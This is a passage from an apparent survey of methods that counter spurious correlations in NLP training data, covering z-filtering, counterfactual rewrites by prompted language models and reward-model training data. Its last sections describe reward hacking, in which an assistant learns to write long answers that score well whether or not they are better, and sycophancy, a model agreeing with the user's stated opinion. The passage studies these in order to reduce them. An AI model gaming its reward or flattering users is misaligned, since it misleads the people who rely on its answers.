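1. Start with an empty set of accepted examples.
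2. Compute $z$ for every feature over the accepted set, and list the 20 highest-scoring features for each label.
3. Take a new batch, reject every example that has a feature on its own label's list, and accept the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no examples are left.

If "nobody" is on the list for contradictions, the filter rejects contradictions with that word but accepts entailments with it. Once the word's score falls far enough, it drops off the list, and the filter can accept contradictions with "nobody" again.

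The filter discarded about 85% of the SNLI generator's output, compared with 77% of SNLI itself, so the generator had reproduced the correlations in its training data and possibly strengthened them. Wu and colleagues concluded that adding the unfiltered output to the training set would make the problem worse.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) found a milder effect with a newer model, Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on MultiNLI. Among pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, 90% are entailments in MultiNLI and 92% were in the generated text, so the generator copied the correlation without making it much stronger. Further training on the unfiltered output did not consistently lower accuracy on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on this overlap, although extra MultiNLI data usually gave better results. When the generated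 examples were selected so that overlap matched the label perfectly, accuracy on overlapping pairs that are not entailments fell towards zero.

Larger models prompted without fine-tuning have the same weakness. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting, 2024), classifiers given only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on pairs written by GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7B. In *FinNLI* (2025), Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues applied z-filtering to hypotheses that Llama 3.1 wrote about company reports. The word "may" had a score of 94.7 for the neutral label before filtering, and the highest score of any feature afterwards was 35.2.

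### Retraining the generator

To waste less output, Wu and colleagues trained the generator to produce fewer pairs that the filter rejects. They ran the filter on SNLI, which left 127,000 accepted pairs and about 422,000 rejected ones, and fine-tuned the generator again on both sets. The unlikelihood penalty applies only to the offending words in rejected pairs, and all other words get the ordinary loss. For a contradiction that begins "Nobody is", for example, training makes "nobody" less likely after the contradiction label. If the offending feature is the length of the hypothesis, the penalty applies to all its words. Penalising every word of every rejected pair made the output ungrammatical. After retraining, the filter accepted about 40% of the pairs that had passed the label check, up from 15%.

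In the final SNLI training set, the highest score of any feature was 17.5, down from 436. A rare word can have a low score and still correlate strongly with a label. For example, a word that occurs in only 144 hypotheses scores 17 even if all of them are contradictions.

### Results on challenge sets

Wu and colleagues trained BERT on the new data and tested it on three kinds of challenge set, each made to defeat known shortcuts. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests the word-overlap shortcut with pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the first sentence does not entail the second. The third is a suite of seven tests from *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*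 (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), which includes HANS, antonyms, misspellings and pairs in reverse order.

For the SNLI columns below, the training data came from SNLI. For the other two, it came from MultiNLI.

| Training data | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | HANS | Suite average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 80.3% | 54.4% | 71.2% |
| Original, plus generated pairs without its most biased features | 90.7% | 81.8% | 62.6% | 74.3% |
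| Original and generated pairs, filtered separately | 88.1% | 82.8% | 65.1% | 75.2% |
| Filtered original, plus generated pairs filtered against it | 88.1% | 82.8% | 67.7% | 75.4% |

Filtering the original data as well gave the best results on the challenge sets but lowered the score by more than two points on the ordinary SNLI test, where the shortcuts still work. Keeping all the original data avoided that loss but improved the challenge-set results less.

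HANS accounts for nearly half of the improvement on the suite, and its results are unstable. With filtered data, the standard deviation over five runs was between 3.5 and 5.9 points. Baseline scores also differ: without new data, Wu and colleagues' BERT scored 53.5% on the HANS part of the suite, while Liu and colleagues' BERT scored 63.8% with the same kind of training. Against the second baseline, the gain on HANS would be about 3 points instead of 13.

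Baselines also differ in the comparison with simple augmentation. Liu and colleagues doubled the MultiNLI training set by swapping premise and hypothesis in every pair, which raised the average on the suite by 1.2 points, from 72.4% to 73.6%. The full pipeline reached 75.4%, a gain of 4.2 points from a lower baseline. Swapping helped mainly on the reversed pairs and not at all on HANS. It needs no generator, but it does need a way to relabel some pairs. A contradiction remains a contradiction in reverse, while the other two labels can change, so Liu and colleagues had several RoBERTa-large classifiers relabel those pairs. In a sample of 50 swapped pairs, human annotators agreed with 84% of the labels.

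None of these figures is a worst-group accuracy. MultiNLI groups are usually based on negation words, whereas SNLI-hard mixes many shortcuts and HANS tests word overlap. The filter removed links between words such as "nobody" and contradiction, but that doesn't show how much accuracy rose for entailments that contain a negation word.

The shortcut that HANS tests persists in models newer than BERT. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MultiNLI correctly classified only 39% and 45% of the non-entailed HANS pairs.

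### Which steps produced the gain

Wu and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI data from partial versions of the pipeline:

| Training data | Examples | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 549,000 | 80.3% |
| Original, z-filtered | 127,000 | 80.5% |
| Generated, no filter | 549,000 | 76.1% |
| Generated, label check only | 549,000 | 80.4% |
| Generated, label check and z-filter | 549,000 | 80.7% |
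| Filtered original plus filtered generated | 549,000 | 82.4% |
| The same, from the generator before retraining | 549,000 | 82.2% |

The label check made the largest difference to accuracy, more than four points. This may be partly because it used RoBERTa-large, a stronger model than the BERT classifier trained on the pairs that passed. Retraining the generator made almost no difference to accuracy when the datasets were the same size, so its main benefit is that fewer pairs are discarded.

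Filtering SNLI without adding generated pairs removed three quarters of the data and did not change accuracy. Generated pairs alone were no better than the original ones. Combining filtered human pairs with filtered generated ones improved accuracy. Adding the first generator's output to the original data with only the label check gave 80.9% accuracy, even with a total of 1.1 million examples.

*Product of experts*, a method that adds no data, did about as well on SNLI-hard. During training, it multiplies the main model's predictions by those of a deliberately biased model. Where the biased model already gives the right answer, the main model has little left to learn, so it depends less on the shortcut. The main model is used alone at test time. With the original SNLI data, product of experts reached 82.9% on SNLI-hard and kept 90.3% on the ordinary test. On HANS, Wu and colleagues list three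 earlier methods without generated data that scored between 69.1% and 71.2%, all above their own 67.7%.

The generated data has two advantages. One generated dataset was used for all of the MultiNLI tests, while the settings for product of experts came from a separate search for each challenge set. The generated data can also be combined with product of experts, which reached 84.5% on SNLI-hard.

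### The list of suspect features

The z-filter can only act on features in its list, but lengthening the list can create a different problem. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates it with four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced by word. A classifier could still memorise the word pairs and then label "not very good" as positive. Balancing the pairs as well would prevent this, but it would also remove everything the classifier could learn from the set, since each pair has only one label. The z-filter avoids this outcome because it never removes correlations completely.

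Schwartz and Stanovsky also object that some correlations are worth keeping. People who receive a gift are usually happy, and a reader with no other information should assume so. In natural language inference, this objection applies to "not", which is partly causal, but much less to "sleeping", which became a sign of contradiction only because of how crowd workers wrote SNLI.

A filter can also remove a word almost entirely. Gardner and colleagues give the example of "nobody", which in SNLI occurs almost only in contradictions. The dataset lacks entailments with "nobody", such as an empty street described as a street with nobody in it. The filter would accept such a pair, but no step in the pipeline makes the generator produce one. Retraining only makes "nobody" rarer in contradictions. The pipeline therefore weakens correlations mostly by leaving out common combinations, and it adds examples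 to minority groups only to the extent that the generator happens to produce them.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the listing of suspect patterns. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes patterns as short computer programs, such as a test for the word "never". Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A second model then edits each remaining pattern out of some examples without changing their meaning, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction changes. On MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six.

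Ravuru and Srivastava use these patterns to form groups for last-layer retraining instead of generating new training data. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On CivilComments, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%, the same as retraining with human group labels. The patterns could also serve as the feature list for a z-filter.

### Looser rewrites of film reviews

The film review generator of Howard and colleagues needs no list of suspect features, because it makes label-flipping edits. Their method, NeuroCounterfactuals, keeps the topic of a sentence but lets the model rewrite the rest:

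1. Find the words in the review that name things, such as "film" or "source material", by matching them to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts.
2. Take a copy of GPT-2 large fine-tuned only on sentences with the opposite sentiment.
3. Give it the start of the review, either the first word or the longest opening that a classifier rates as neutral.
4. Search for a likely continuation that contains the words from step 1, with a large penalty for each one that is missing.

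In one positive review, the writer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game and could not wait to buy it for the PS2. Wang and Culotta's antonym method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which left the review positive. The looser method kept the opening about renting the console but changed the ending so that the writer could not recommend the game.

Howard and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,173 sentences from IMDb reviews, with different counterfactual examples added. The accuracies are averages over 30 runs:

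| Examples added | IMDb | Human rewrites | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 92.1% | 77.9% | 94.7% | 90.4% |
| Antonym swaps | 92.9% | 94.0% | 77.1% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals from the first word | 92.6% | 93.4% | 78.0% | 95.0% | 92.3% |
| NeuroCounterfactuals from a neutral opening | 92.7% | 95.0% | 78.8% | 94.5% | 92.2% |
| Human rewrites | 92.6% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |

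Training on the generated examples gave slightly higher accuracy than training on human rewrites on Yelp and Amazon, but clearly lower accuracy on Twitter. Adding the generated examples raised accuracy on the human rewrites by up to three points. Most gains outside film reviews were small, and the largest was about two points, on Amazon. Accuracy on a second set of film reviews, SST-2, also rose by two points, but the generators had been fine-tuned on that dataset, including its test sentences, so some of that gain may come from leakage.

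These results are surprising given how poor the labels were. In a sample of 50 reviews, only 46% of the rewrites from a neutral opening were grammatical and had the intended sentiment, compared with 28% of the antonym swaps. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Howard and colleagues did not filter out the failures, and filtering might have raised accuracy further.

Looser rewrites did not always improve accuracy. Among several generated versions of each review, training on those closest to the original gave 92.0% on Amazon, against 91.5% for the most distant. Dropping the required words, so that the model wrote a new review with the opposite sentiment, lowered accuracy on every test except IMDb. Increasing the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489 raised accuracy on expert-edited IMDb reviews but not on Amazon.

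The method also needs a separate fine-tuned generator for each label, which suits positive and negative reviews better than a task like natural language inference, where the label depends on two sentences. A large language model can take the label, the topic and the feature to change from a prompt. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts one to write counterexamples for the word pairs that best predict a label.

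## Rewriting text with prompted large language models

Wu et al. and Howard et al. had to fine-tune GPT-2 before it could write usable examples. Newer language models follow instructions, so researchers can describe an edit in a prompt with a few examples instead of training a generator. They have used such models to rewrite a doctor's notes in another doctor's style, reverse the sentiment of film reviews and turn contradictions into entailments by changing one phrase. The rewrites are usually fluent, which makes their errors harder to notice.

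### From fine-tuning to prompting

In *DISCO*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) prompted a large general-purpose model to change single phrases in sentence pairs, and used a natural language inference classifier to discard the failed edits. Smaller classifiers trained with the remaining pairs scored 6 percentage points higher on a stress test than classifiers trained without them, and 2 points higher on data from other sources.

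*Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of prompt. The model receives a hypothesis and a premise with a gap, and has to fill the gap with words that make the hypothesis true. In one worked example, the hypothesis is "A man dove into the water", the premise is "A man jumps highly in front" followed by the gap, and the sample answer is "of a large diving pool". To get a contradiction instead, a researcher only has to change the instruction.

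A prompt can also include facts that are missing from the original text, and some rewrites are impossible without them.

### Rewriting a note as another doctor would

Hospitals often send patients with a particular condition to particular doctors. A classifier trained on one hospital's notes can then use a doctor's writing style to predict the condition, which fails at a hospital with different doctors. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) treats the author of a note as the spurious feature. Ideally, the training set would contain a version of every note as each author would have written it, with the label unchanged (a label-keeping edit).

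A doctor's notes reflect both the doctor's writing style and their patients. If one doctor mostly sees people with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a model that imitates those notes may invent a reading for another doctor's patient. To avoid this, Feder and colleagues' method, CATO, matches patients on information stored outside the note, such as medications, lab results and vital signs. CATO assumes that doctor and text are linked only through these records and the doctor's writing style, and it needs matching patients for each doctor.

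CATO has a version for single texts, which works by prompting:

1. Find texts with the same label and similar background information, but a different value of the spurious feature.
2. Show them to a language model and ask it to rewrite the original text in their style.
3. Give the rewrite the original label, and train on the originals and rewrites together.

For hospital stays, a second version compares notes from two points in time, a technique that economists call difference-in-differences. Each patient has a progress note from during the stay and a discharge summary from the end, and a language model turns each note into a list of numbers. Suppose doctor A wrote both notes for patient $i$. For a similar patient $j$, doctor A wrote the progress note and doctor B the discharge summary. The estimate of the summary that B would have written for patient $i$ is

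$$\hat{x}_i(B) = x_i^{pre} + (x_j - x_j^{pre})$$

where $x^{pre}$ stands for the progress note and $x$ for the discharge summary. If one number is 2 in patient $i$'s progress note and rises from 3 to 7 between patient $j$'s two notes, the estimate is 6. The formula assumes that the change from one note to the next would have been the same for both patients. Its output is a list of numbers that a classifier can train on, not a note that a person can read.

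Feder and colleagues trained their classifiers on MIMIC-III, which contains over 2 million notes by about 3,500 health workers at one Boston hospital. The main task was to find medical conditions in the notes, and the classifiers were tested on 826 records from other institutions. Compared with standard training, the difference-in-differences version raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8, averaged over five runs. Reweighting and group DRO produced smaller gains.

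*Untargeted generation*, which asks a model for more examples without controlling the spurious feature, helped less outside the training hospital than any of these methods. Within the training hospital, it was the only method that improved the results, and only slightly. A second task, recognising the sections of a note without their headings, showed the same pattern.

CATO's advantage was smaller in a third task, finding personal details left in supposedly anonymous notes. On notes from elsewhere, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 with standard training, 66.5 with untargeted generation, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with CATO. Reweighting achieved about 60% of CATO's gain over standard training without any new examples.

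The main clinical results come from arithmetic on the numerical representations, so they provide little evidence about prompting. Feder and colleagues tested prompted rewriting on restaurant reviews.

### Why untargeted rewriting hurt

Feder and colleagues used 1,755 short reviews from the restaurant booking site OpenTable, 1,000 for training and 755 for testing. They trained a logistic regression on word counts to predict whether the overall rating was at least three out of five. The spurious feature was whether the review mentioned the food. They left out some reviews to create a correlation of 0.72 between this feature and the label.

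GPT-4 rewrote reviews in three ways. For untargeted generation, it rewrote a review in the style of another picked at random, which produced 1,000 new examples. Conditional generation used pairs of reviews with matching ratings and produced 926. CATO used pairs with matching food and overall ratings in which only one review mentioned the food, and produced 2,537.

| Method | Accuracy on the original data | Accuracy with the added correlation |
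|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Untargeted generation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional generation | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Untargeted generation was worse than adding nothing, probably because of wrong labels. Two random reviews often have different ratings, and in their published prompt, Feder and colleagues tell GPT-4 to give the rewrite the same scores as the second review. If the rewrite keeps the first review's label, the label is often wrong. If it takes the second review's label, it is one more example from the same correlated data. The drop on the original data, from 0.85 to 0.80, suggests that wrong labels were the cause, because Feder and colleagues had not added a correlation there.

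Matching the ratings avoids this problem. It also helps when GPT-4 has to add a comment about the food to a review that doesn't mention it. The dataset still records what the reviewer thought of the food, so the matched reviews can guide GPT-4 towards a suitable opinion.

CATO's five-point lead over conditional generation is less clear. Some of it may come from quantity, since CATO had 2.7 times as many rewrites, and with 755 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Feder and colleagues write that conditional generation does not improve performance, but in their results its accuracy is six points higher than that of standard training when the correlation is present.

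### Choosing which words to flip

For label-flipping edits, two methods from 2025 use classifiers to find the words that determine the label, and a language model to change them.

Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *COBA*, found that classifiers disagree about which words matter. They trained several on the same film reviews and listed the five most important words for each. Depending on how they measured importance, all the classifiers shared a word in only 7% to 9% of cases on IMDb. For a review of a Nancy Drew film, BERT gave high importance to "Nancy". Their method, CoBA, therefore takes a vote:

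1. GPT-4o-mini breaks the text into triples of subject, predicate and object. "I love In-N-Out" becomes (I, love, In-N-Out).
2. Five classifiers each name their five most important words. CoBA treats words named by a majority as core features, and the others as spurious.
3. The language model rewrites triples that contain a core word so that the label changes. Any triple with a spurious word stays as it is.
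4. A program swaps gendered words, shuffles the remaining triples and deletes a few of them.
5. GPT-4o-mini writes a new text from the triples.

The vote identifies features that many classifiers use, but these may not determine the label. All five classifiers would probably rely on a strong shortcut such as "nobody" in SNLI, so CoBA would treat it as a core feature.

The method of Zhang and colleagues, called DICT, uses a single classifier but also trains the language model on its own output:

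1. Train RoBERTa-large on the sentence pairs, and find the three phrases in each premise to which its last layer pays most attention.
2. Blank out one phrase at a time, and have Qwen2.5, an open language model, suggest several replacements that would give the pair a chosen new label.
3. Score each new premise $\hat{P}$ against the original $P$ by how much it raises RoBERTa's probability of the new label $\hat{l}$, with the hypothesis $H$ unchanged:

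$$\delta = p(\hat{l} \mid \hat{P}, H) - p(\hat{l} \mid P, H)$$

4. Pair the best suggestion with one that scored below 0.7. Fine-tune Qwen on about 25,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected one less likely.
5. Generate again, keep the suggestions that score above 0.7, and retrain RoBERTa on the old and new pairs, with less weight on the new ones.

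Fine-tuning thus returns in step 4, but without human labels or a separate generator for each class.

DICT improved RoBERTa on every ordinary test set that Zhang and colleagues tried. On 20,000 ambiguous pairs from SNLI, F1 rose from 58.3 to 64.9 with the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen. It reached 63.1 without the preference training and 61.3 with human rewrites. On the matched MultiNLI test set, F1 rose from 87.3 to 89.4. The results depended heavily on the weight given to generated pairs. On the ambiguous SNLI pairs, F1 was 64.9 with a weight of 0.6 but only 60.9 when generated and original pairs counted equally. The published score is the highest of the six settings, so it may be slightly too high.

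CoBA's gains look larger. When BERT was trained with its examples, accuracy rose from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDb, from 82.4% to 91.1% on MultiNLI, and from 52.3% to 87.2% on the human rewrites of Kaushik and colleagues.

Some of these baselines are surprisingly low. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT scored 86.1% on the rewritten reviews after training on original reviews alone, nearly matching BERT with CoBA. Results for AutoCAD, an earlier method that fills gaps with a smaller language model, also differ between the papers. It added 7.4 points on MultiNLI for Jin and colleagues, who used BERT, but only 0.1 for Zhang and colleagues, who used RoBERTa-large. RoBERTa-large may have gained less because a stronger classifier has less room to improve, but it is hard to explain why BERT ended up ahead (89.8% accuracy against an F1 of 87.4).

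Much of CoBA's benefit may also come from varied wording. When Jin and colleagues rebuilt the IMDb reviews from unmodified triples, BERT reached 94.9%, half a point less than with the full method. Classifiers trained on IMDb and tested on the shorter SST-2 reviews had a ROC-AUC of 83.2% with CoBA and 83.0% with ordinary paraphrases.

Neither paper compares its rewrites with the same number of ordinary examples. DICT added 16,403 generated pairs to the 20,000 ambiguous ones, although SNLI has about 550,000 human-written pairs to draw from. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) made this comparison for human rewrites and found no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data.

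### Starting from the suspicious words

A more direct approach is to find the shortcut first and write examples that contradict it. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Jaimes ranks pairs of adjacent words $w$ by how well they predict a label $l$:

$$\text{score}(w,l) = \log \mathrm{count}(w,l) \cdot \log \frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

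In SNLI, "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in contradictions, and scores about 8.2. "In the" occurs 33,127 times but scores only about 2.2, because 42% of the pairs containing it are contradictions. Using the logarithm of the count keeps very common words from dominating the list.

Jaimes then takes examples whose hypothesis contains one of the top 20 word pairs, and has GPT-5 mini make a small change to the premise that changes the label, leaving the hypothesis as it is. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", an edited premise puts two boys on a trampoline inside. Entailments become contradictions, contradictions become entailments, and neutral examples are split equally between the two. Each suspicious word pair then occurs with its usual label only half the time, as "nobody is" does with contradiction.

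Unlike Wu and colleagues' filter, this method can therefore supply the missing entailments with "nobody".

The classifier was ELECTRA-Small, a small model related to BERT, already trained on SNLI. Jaimes fine-tuned it further on 14,631 original pairs and their 14,631 edited versions, either alone or with 29,262 ordinary SNLI pairs redrawn for each of three passes through the data. *Consistency* is the share of cases in which the classifier labels both the original and the edited version correctly.

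| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus fresh ordinary pairs | 88.4% | 81.0% |

Adding ordinary data prevented most of the loss on the ordinary test without reducing consistency. Jaimes did not test a fixed set of ordinary pairs, so it is unclear whether drawing fresh ones matters. The consistency test used 468 original pairs and 468 edits made the same way as the training edits, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with GPT-5 mini's edits. A challenge set such as HANS would be a better test.

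A word can also predict a label in the data without affecting the classifier. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava) tests whether the classifier is affected by having GPT-4o edit the text without changing its label. If an edit fails the method's checks, GPT-4o is told why and tries again. Removing negation words from MultiNLI hypotheses lowered the probability BERT assigned to contradiction by 7.9 points on average. Reducing the word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the probability it assigned to entailment by up to 15 points.

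The pattern most strongly linked to a label paired a premise containing "always", "all" or "every" with a hypothesis containing "never", "none" or "no". It did not pass the test on either BERT or RoBERTa, but with only 27 examples, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

None of the 13 patterns tested on two sets of film reviews counted as shortcuts. The patterns were words such as "terrible", and BERT's predictions hardly changed when GPT-4o expressed the same opinion in other words.

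Ravuru and Srivastava keep the edited texts out of the training set because they want to avoid adding new artefacts and because Joshi and He found that the benefit of counterfactual examples depends on the type of edit. The classifier can't learn a wrong label from an edit used only for testing, though such an edit can still lead to a wrong conclusion about one feature.

### Edits that change the label by accident

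A rewrite meant to keep the label can remove the information the label depends on. In an example from Feder and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a fictional discharge summary and then rewrote it more concisely. The original describes a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension. The rewrite replaces his age with "middle-aged" and omits the hypertension, so the original labels would no longer be correct for a classifier that detects medical conditions.

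Label-flipping edits can fail to produce the intended label. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis is "The girl is looking for her baby brother," and the edited premise has a girl holding a baby in her arms. DICT labels the pair a contradiction, but "neutral" would be a better label because the baby may not be her brother.

CoBA can keep phrases that support the old label because it leaves some triples unchanged. In a negative review of a film by Sean Penn, it changed the verdict to "great" but kept the complaints about the timeline and the evil brother's missing motive. The result is mostly positive, but less clearly so than the human rewrite, which fixed those complaints too. CoBA doesn't change triples that contain both a core and a spurious word, so a decisive phrase can keep its old meaning.

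The methods differ widely in how they check for errors:

| Method | Check on the label | Treatment of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| CATO | Manual inspection of rewrites | Changed; a statistical comparison with real texts is possible |
| CoBA | No filter | Words classed as spurious stay in the text |
| DICT | RoBERTa's probability of the new label must rise by more than 0.7 | Hypothesis stays fixed; no separate check |
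| Jaimes | GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash must both approve | Suspicious phrase stays in the fixed hypothesis |
| UNMASK | Qwen3-32B must approve | A program confirms that the pattern is gone |

DICT's check is partly circular because it uses RoBERTa, trained on the biased data, to select the phrases to change, rank the results and filter them. Zhang and colleagues report that 82% of the edits reached the intended label, but that figure also relies on RoBERTa's predictions.

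One of Jaimes's two judges is the model that wrote the edits, so it may overlook its own mistakes. The judges must also assume that the premise describes the entire scene, so that anyone it does not mention is absent. This assumption suits SNLI, whose premises are picture captions. In most other text, a person the premise does not mention might still be there, so the right label would be neutral.

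UNMASK uses one model to write edits and a model from a different family to judge them, and it is the only one of these methods with a published human audit. One reviewer read 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label (45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 online comments). The errors were small, such as changing "never" to "rarely". An error rate of 6% may be acceptable for measuring an average effect, but in training data the wrong labels could be concentrated in the minority groups that the edits are meant to help.

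Sometimes it is unclear whether an edit should change the label. UNMASK reports derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid" as one shortcut in CivilComments. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, more than any other pattern. But insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so much of that drop may be correct.

### Edits that leave traces of the old feature

When a language model rewrites a note in another writer's style, some of the original style may remain. Feder and colleagues simulated such incomplete edits with artificial data in which the spurious feature had eight values. A perfect edit moved the feature from its old value to the new one, while a poor edit moved it only about 20% of the way. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, even the poor edits gave better accuracy than reweighting. With many more examples, reweighting did better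 than the poor edits, because it approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow, while the error from poor edits remains.

To detect such traces in real notes, Feder and colleagues suggest comparing the rewrites in one doctor's style with real notes that doctor wrote about similar patients. A statistical test can then estimate how much the two sets differ, if there are enough real notes by each doctor.

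UNMASK can check each edit by running the program that defines the pattern. The human reviewer agreed that the pattern was gone in 98 of the 100 edits. A language model would be a less reliable checker. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B agreed with the programs 94% of the time overall, but only 85% when a pattern combined several conditions. However, no short program can recognise a doctor's style, and the programs miss near-synonyms that have the same effect on the classifier.

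Label-flipping edits are supposed to keep the spurious feature, but they can create new patterns. Jaimes never turns a pair into a neutral one, so neutral pairs make up only a sixth of the original and edited pairs combined, and about a quarter of the training data once the ordinary pairs are included. If GPT-5 mini's premises have a recognisable style, the classifier can learn that it means "not neutral".

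Edits to the premise may also strengthen an old shortcut, predicting entailment when the premise and hypothesis share words. GPT-5 mini made "A tall human standing" true by adding "tall" to a premise about a man in front of a class, and DICT made "The earth globe is purple" true by adding "purple" to the premise. Copying a word from the hypothesis increases the word overlap that HANS tests. Neither Jaimes nor Zhang and colleagues report results on HANS, so it is unknown whether their classifiers rely on overlap more than before.

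## Generated pairs for training reward models

A *reward model* is a language model that scores an assistant's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the one people preferred. It can learn a spurious feature just as a classifier can, but the effects also reach the assistant, because developers use the reward model's scores to train it. If long answers get high scores, the assistant learns to write long answers whether or not they are better, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

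In the usual set-up, the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r$. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer 88%. Training raises this probability for the answers people chose. A model can do well at this without using the prompt if some property of the answers predicts the choice. Pairwise reward models, which read both answers together and pick one, have the same weakness.

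### How length stands in for quality

People choose longer answers more often because longer answers often contain more information, but an answer can be longer without being much more useful. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. One is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other makes the same three points in 41 words, with phrases such as "muscular fortification through resistance training", and is hardly more useful. If 80% of the chosen answers were longer, a reward model could be right 80% of the time by counting words, as *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out. The share was around 60% in that paper's own training data. When most of the chosen answers are longer, the pairs in which the shorter answer is better are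 the minority groups.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o added one feature to an answer and then rewrote the result without it, so that both versions were in GPT-4o's style. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and for vagueness. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

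Lists were an exception. People favored them about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed in only 12.6% of cases. A list can make an answer easier to read, so a reward model should not be trained to ignore formatting entirely.

### Templates with a known answer

The simplest way to break such a link needs no generator. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, used fill-in templates against *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with the user. They trained the assistant itself, not a reward model, but the same examples could train either. They built them in four steps:

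1. Take a labelled example from one of 17 public text datasets, such as "this movie is great" with the label "positive".
2. Turn it into a true or false claim, for instance that the sentence is not positive.
3. Insert the claim into a fixed template in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with it and asks for the assistant's view.
4. Remove the professor's opinion and ask the model about the claim alone. If it answers wrongly, discard the example.

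The correct answer depends only on the claim, so the user's opinion no longer predicts it. The filter removes claims that the model can't already identify as true or false, because training on them can only teach it to agree or disagree at random. A model with 62 billion parameters behaved erratically without the filter and almost perfectly with it.

Starting from 100,000 examples, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of Flan-PaLM, Google's instruction-following model. On political and other questions with no correct answer, the fine-tuned models repeated the user's opinion between 4.7% and 10.0% less often. They also tested the models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before fine-tuning, the three larger models rejected nearly all of the false sums when the user gave no opinion, but the models mostly accepted them when the user agreed with them. After fine-tuning, the three larger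 models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, but the smallest accepted every one.

The training data contained no arithmetic or politics, so the effect carried over to new subjects. Fine-tuning took from 20 minutes on 64 chips to six hours on 512. However, a template requires a spurious feature that someone has already identified and a question with a known answer, and few requests to an assistant have a known answer.

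### Recombining existing answers

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM (robust reward model), pairs prompts with answers to other prompts. It does not require naming the spurious features, because most of them, such as length, formatting and stock phrases, depend only on the answer, whereas quality depends on how the answer fits the prompt.

For each prompt, it takes the two original answers and the four answers from two other examples chosen at random. Six answers form 15 pairs, of which one is the original and 14 are new. Simple rules label the new pairs:

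- In eight pairs, one answer belongs to the prompt and the other does not. The one that belongs wins, even if people originally rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither answer belongs to the prompt, and the label is a tie.

For a question about exercise, a ten-word answer on the topic beats a long pancake recipe, and the recipe ties with an essay on tax law. Both chosen and rejected answers can win, so the winner is no more likely than the loser to be longer.

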